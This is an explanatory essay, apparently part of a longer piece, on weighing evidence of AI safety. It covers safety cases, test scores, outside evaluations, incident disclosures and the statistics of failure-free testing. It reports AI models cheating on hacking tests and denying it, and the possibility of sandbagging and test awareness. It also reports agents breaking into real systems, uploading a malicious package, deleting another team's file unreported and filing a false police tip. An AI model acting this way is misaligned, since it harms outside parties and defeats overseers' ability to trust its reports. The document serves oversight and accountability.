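The reviewers cited two accidents to challenge the idea that a saboteur would need stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases a single bad change got past the ordinary checks without anyone hiding it. Accidents don't prove that a saboteur would have succeeded, but these two make it less plausible that only an expert in stealth could.

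The reviewers used likelihood-ratio reasoning to weigh the test results, but chose not to assign numbers because the judgements were subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use, which the safety case needed to show.

The case also left some of its limits unstated. It did not define "severe harm" or specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Nor did it explain what would invalidate it. That is a serious gap because the case relied on the absence of certain abilities, which developers may add as they work to make models more capable.

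The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing the case and thought it unusually clear for the field. They held it to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether the company had used it to make one. Some of their criticisms would be harsh if applied to a research paper.

### Why driving records transfer poorly

Waymo's record is informative because miles of city driving are similar to one another, and because police and insurers were already counting human crashes, which provided a baseline for comparison. A general-purpose AI model's tasks vary much more, and there is no similar existing record of human errors to compare it with.

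Developers also replace models quickly. Anthropic's September 2026 report on its security incidents names at least seven Claude models, which behaved differently. In a simulated replay of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. One version's safety record, good or bad, could therefore mislead people about the next. Clymer and colleagues recommend approving a model only for a set period and letting auditors revoke the approval if new evidence undermines it.

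The uses vary even more than the models. A million safe answers about recipes are almost no evidence about what a model will do when someone asks it to break into a computer, but a developer can count both kinds of answer in the same impressive-looking total.

Test conditions may also differ from real use, a problem that researchers call distribution shift. For example, a few testers may spend weeks looking for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, while millions of users can keep looking for as long as the model is available. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In Anthropic's replay, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so the result doesn't establish what the same models would do on a real network.

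The worst harms are too rare for their risk to be estimated by counting. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model has less than a one in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the formula for failure-free driving, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event. A claim like that has to rest on an argument about causes, as the *Reactor Safety Study* did, and it carries the same risk of false precision.

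### Demonstrations and test scores

Most people's evidence about an AI model comes from using it themselves. Like a test ride, this reveals only common faults. A developer's demonstration has the same limit, and the developer also picks the example.

Demonstrations of failure are more informative than demonstrations of safe behaviour. Anthropic published the full record of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. That record proves the model could do this, whereas a record of it refusing would not prove that it always refuses. Readers could still be misled about how typical the behaviour was, since the model was working on a hacking exercise with its usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

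Test scores cover many more cases, but a score may not measure what its name suggests. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models' performance on hacking exercises in which a model has to find a secret piece of text. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Without those passes, the average fell to 26.1 per cent. Increasingly strict instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not stop it.

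This error is on the cautious side because cheating makes a model look better at hacking than it is. The opposite error is worse, because a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would look harmless when it wasn't. Barrett and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind's safety case for offering no proof that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not done this.

### Outside evaluations

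Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, according to the Ukrainian-language news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Outsiders can ask questions that a developer might prefer to avoid. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. The second result matters to anyone who plans to check a model by asking it what it did.

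The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It publishes each model's results on 17 sets of tests, one of which measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

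OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8 per cent. The choice of scenarios is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but it might explain smaller ones, such as the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0 per cent. The two Google models' rates differ almost eightfold, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how often any one of its models cheats.

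Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to find cheating, so these percentages don't measure the chance that an agent will cheat on an ordinary job. A low score is also not evidence against other dangers, such as help with chemical weapons, which the tracker measures separately. As with factory audits, readers should ask who chose and paid the tester.

Outside testers can also make serious mistakes. Anthropic's first three incidents took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) says the AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" in the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

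There are also too few organisations qualified to audit the leading AI companies, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), though it predicts that demand will produce more, as happened with laboratories that test consumer products. It also recommends that auditors check whether a company's staff actively search for hidden faults, which no test of the model can show.

### Statements by developers and experts

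A developer's statement that a model is safe shows what the company is willing to say publicly, but its value as evidence of safety depends on where the company looked for risks. In February 2026 Anthropic rated one risk from its models as "very low". It later raised the rating to "low" after finding that it had not considered the platforms on which outside contractors chat with its models to help train them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the correction. The earlier rating may have been honest, but Anthropic could not have noticed a danger on platforms it had not checked.

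Safety statements also go out of date. WDBO, an American radio station, quotes an Anthropic report on biological weapons. The company had thought its older models could give little help with dangerous research, so their safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. For its newer models, the company writes, "we cannot make that same assurance."

A safety case with stated limits should lead to corrections like these two. They also give readers a reason to ask when a reassuring statement was made and which model version it covers. Outside experts usually see only what the developer shows them. They also disagree about the risks of advanced AI, so a company can nearly always find one who supports its position.

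### Incident reports

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs.

In a fuller report that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which had said the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It now concluded that they had discounted strong evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly.

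Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. One leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic reran the episode with clearer signs that the network was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

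These reports prove that such failures can happen, and that Anthropic's checks before release had not warned of them. They don't show how likely a failure is in ordinary use. The first three incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those in the first search. All four involved seven runs, about one in 69 million of the records in the wider search. Someone could quote the first figure to alarm people or the second to reassure them. The first covers only hacking tests, and most of the records behind the second showed no sign of internet access.

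Counting incidents is also a bad way to compare companies, because a company that searches hundreds of millions of records will find more incidents than a company that doesn't look. Even a thorough search can miss some. When Anthropic tested a new automated monitor on the incidents, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's own reasoning that the network was simulated.

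The time a company takes to notice a fault is itself evidence. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. They added that Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

A much smaller incident drew a similar complaint. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*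 (2026) quotes the police department calling the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Most of the 81-day delay therefore points to weak monitoring rather than concealment, although a police force might fairly object to both. The police had not known about the tip and might never have traced it, so the disclosure is some evidence that Anthropic reports faults others would miss, though it can't show that the company reports all of them.

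### What people say they want

Surveys suggest that people want someone to have the power to stop a dangerous AI system. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of 3,513 people in the UK in March 2025. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent about two years earlier. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a Gallup poll the same year, 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

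Most respondents in the Heartbeat survey also wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the students Slovic surveyed said a citizen board with the power to close a nuclear plant would most increase their trust in it. These are all stated preferences, so they may not predict what would actually raise trust.

No published survey seems to have covered the same people before and after the incidents of summer 2026, so their effect on public trust is unknown. Even such a survey would have trouble isolating the effect of one company's disclosures, because OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and that was widely reported too. The clearest reactions so far come from the police and members of Congress, who objected to late or incomplete information as well as to what the models did.

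### No failures in 300 tests

An AI assistant might answer a million questions a day about doses of medicine. If its developer asks it 300 test questions and none of the answers is dangerous, the developer can be 95 per cent confident, by the same formula as for failure-free driving, that fewer than about 1 per cent of its answers are dangerous. That could still mean up to about 10,000 dangerous answers a day.

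The true number could be far lower, or even zero. But a perfect score on 300 questions does little to separate a good assistant from one that would hurt a lot of people:

| True rate of dangerous answers | Chance of passing all 300 tests | Dangerous answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 1 |

An assistant that gives one dangerous answer a day is only about 1.35 times as likely to pass the test as one that gives 1,000. To show that the rate of dangerous answers is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million questions without a failure. These figures hold only if the test questions are a random sample of what people ask. If the real questions are harder, the true rate could be above 1 per cent.

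The company might nevertheless publish this summary:

> Our assistant passed 100 per cent of its safety tests. Independent experts checked the results, so you can ask about your medicines with confidence.

Every fact in it could be true. The reader doesn't learn how many tests there were, or whether the experts chose the questions or only checked the arithmetic. An honest version might read:

> We asked our assistant 300 questions about medicine doses, and none of its answers was dangerous. But 300 questions are too few to rule out one dangerous answer in every 100, which would be 10,000 a day. You should always check a dose with a pharmacist or the leaflet. Pharmacists at a university hospital wrote the questions and marked the answers, and we paid the hospital a fixed fee. They tested version 4, in English, one question at a time. They did not test children's doses, long conversations or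 attempts to get round our safeguards. Each month the pharmacists will check 1,000 real answers, chosen at random. If they find a dangerous one, we will withdraw this statement and switch off answers about doses until we have fixed the fault. We will also withdraw this statement if we change the model without repeating the tests.

The uncertainty comes early and as a specific figure, as in the rewritten robotaxi statement. The advice to check with a pharmacist gives people something to do about the uncertainty.

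The monthly check would soon provide stronger evidence than the original tests. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a month's sample has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, and three months' samples have a 95 per cent chance. If only one in 100,000 is dangerous, the company would have to withdraw its statement after about 1 per cent of months. The rule would catch a bad assistant fairly quickly and seldom penalise a good one. But many dangerous answers would go unnoticed in the meantime, so a cautious regulator might insist on a larger sample before the launch.

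### Keeping some details private

Developers can object that a full public account would help people misuse the model. An attacker could use a list of untested areas to decide where to start, and a detailed description of a break-in as partial instructions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers the false police tip, omits the names of affected organisations at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. In one case, a basic software flaw let Claude run commands on somebody else's server, and anyone who knew which server might have tried the same thing.

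The objection is a good reason to keep some details from the public, but regulators and trusted reviewers can see more. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a developer say when it withholds evidence, explain what part that evidence plays in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers examine it. Anthropic briefed the White House and the government agencies whose websites its models had used. It also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examine the hacking incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to records and staff.

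Private review helps the public only if the reviewers can publish their conclusions, including ones the company dislikes. The members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings in full. They also said the company had been unwilling to give them information they had requested, which suggests that developers still have a lot of control over which officials see what.

Much of what people want to know would be of little use to an attacker. The number of failures, their dates, the model version and how long the company took to notice them rarely reveal how to repeat an attack. Gray Swan publishes every model's scores but keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Similarly, the medicine company could publish how many attempts had succeeded but keep secret the exact wording that defeated its safeguards.
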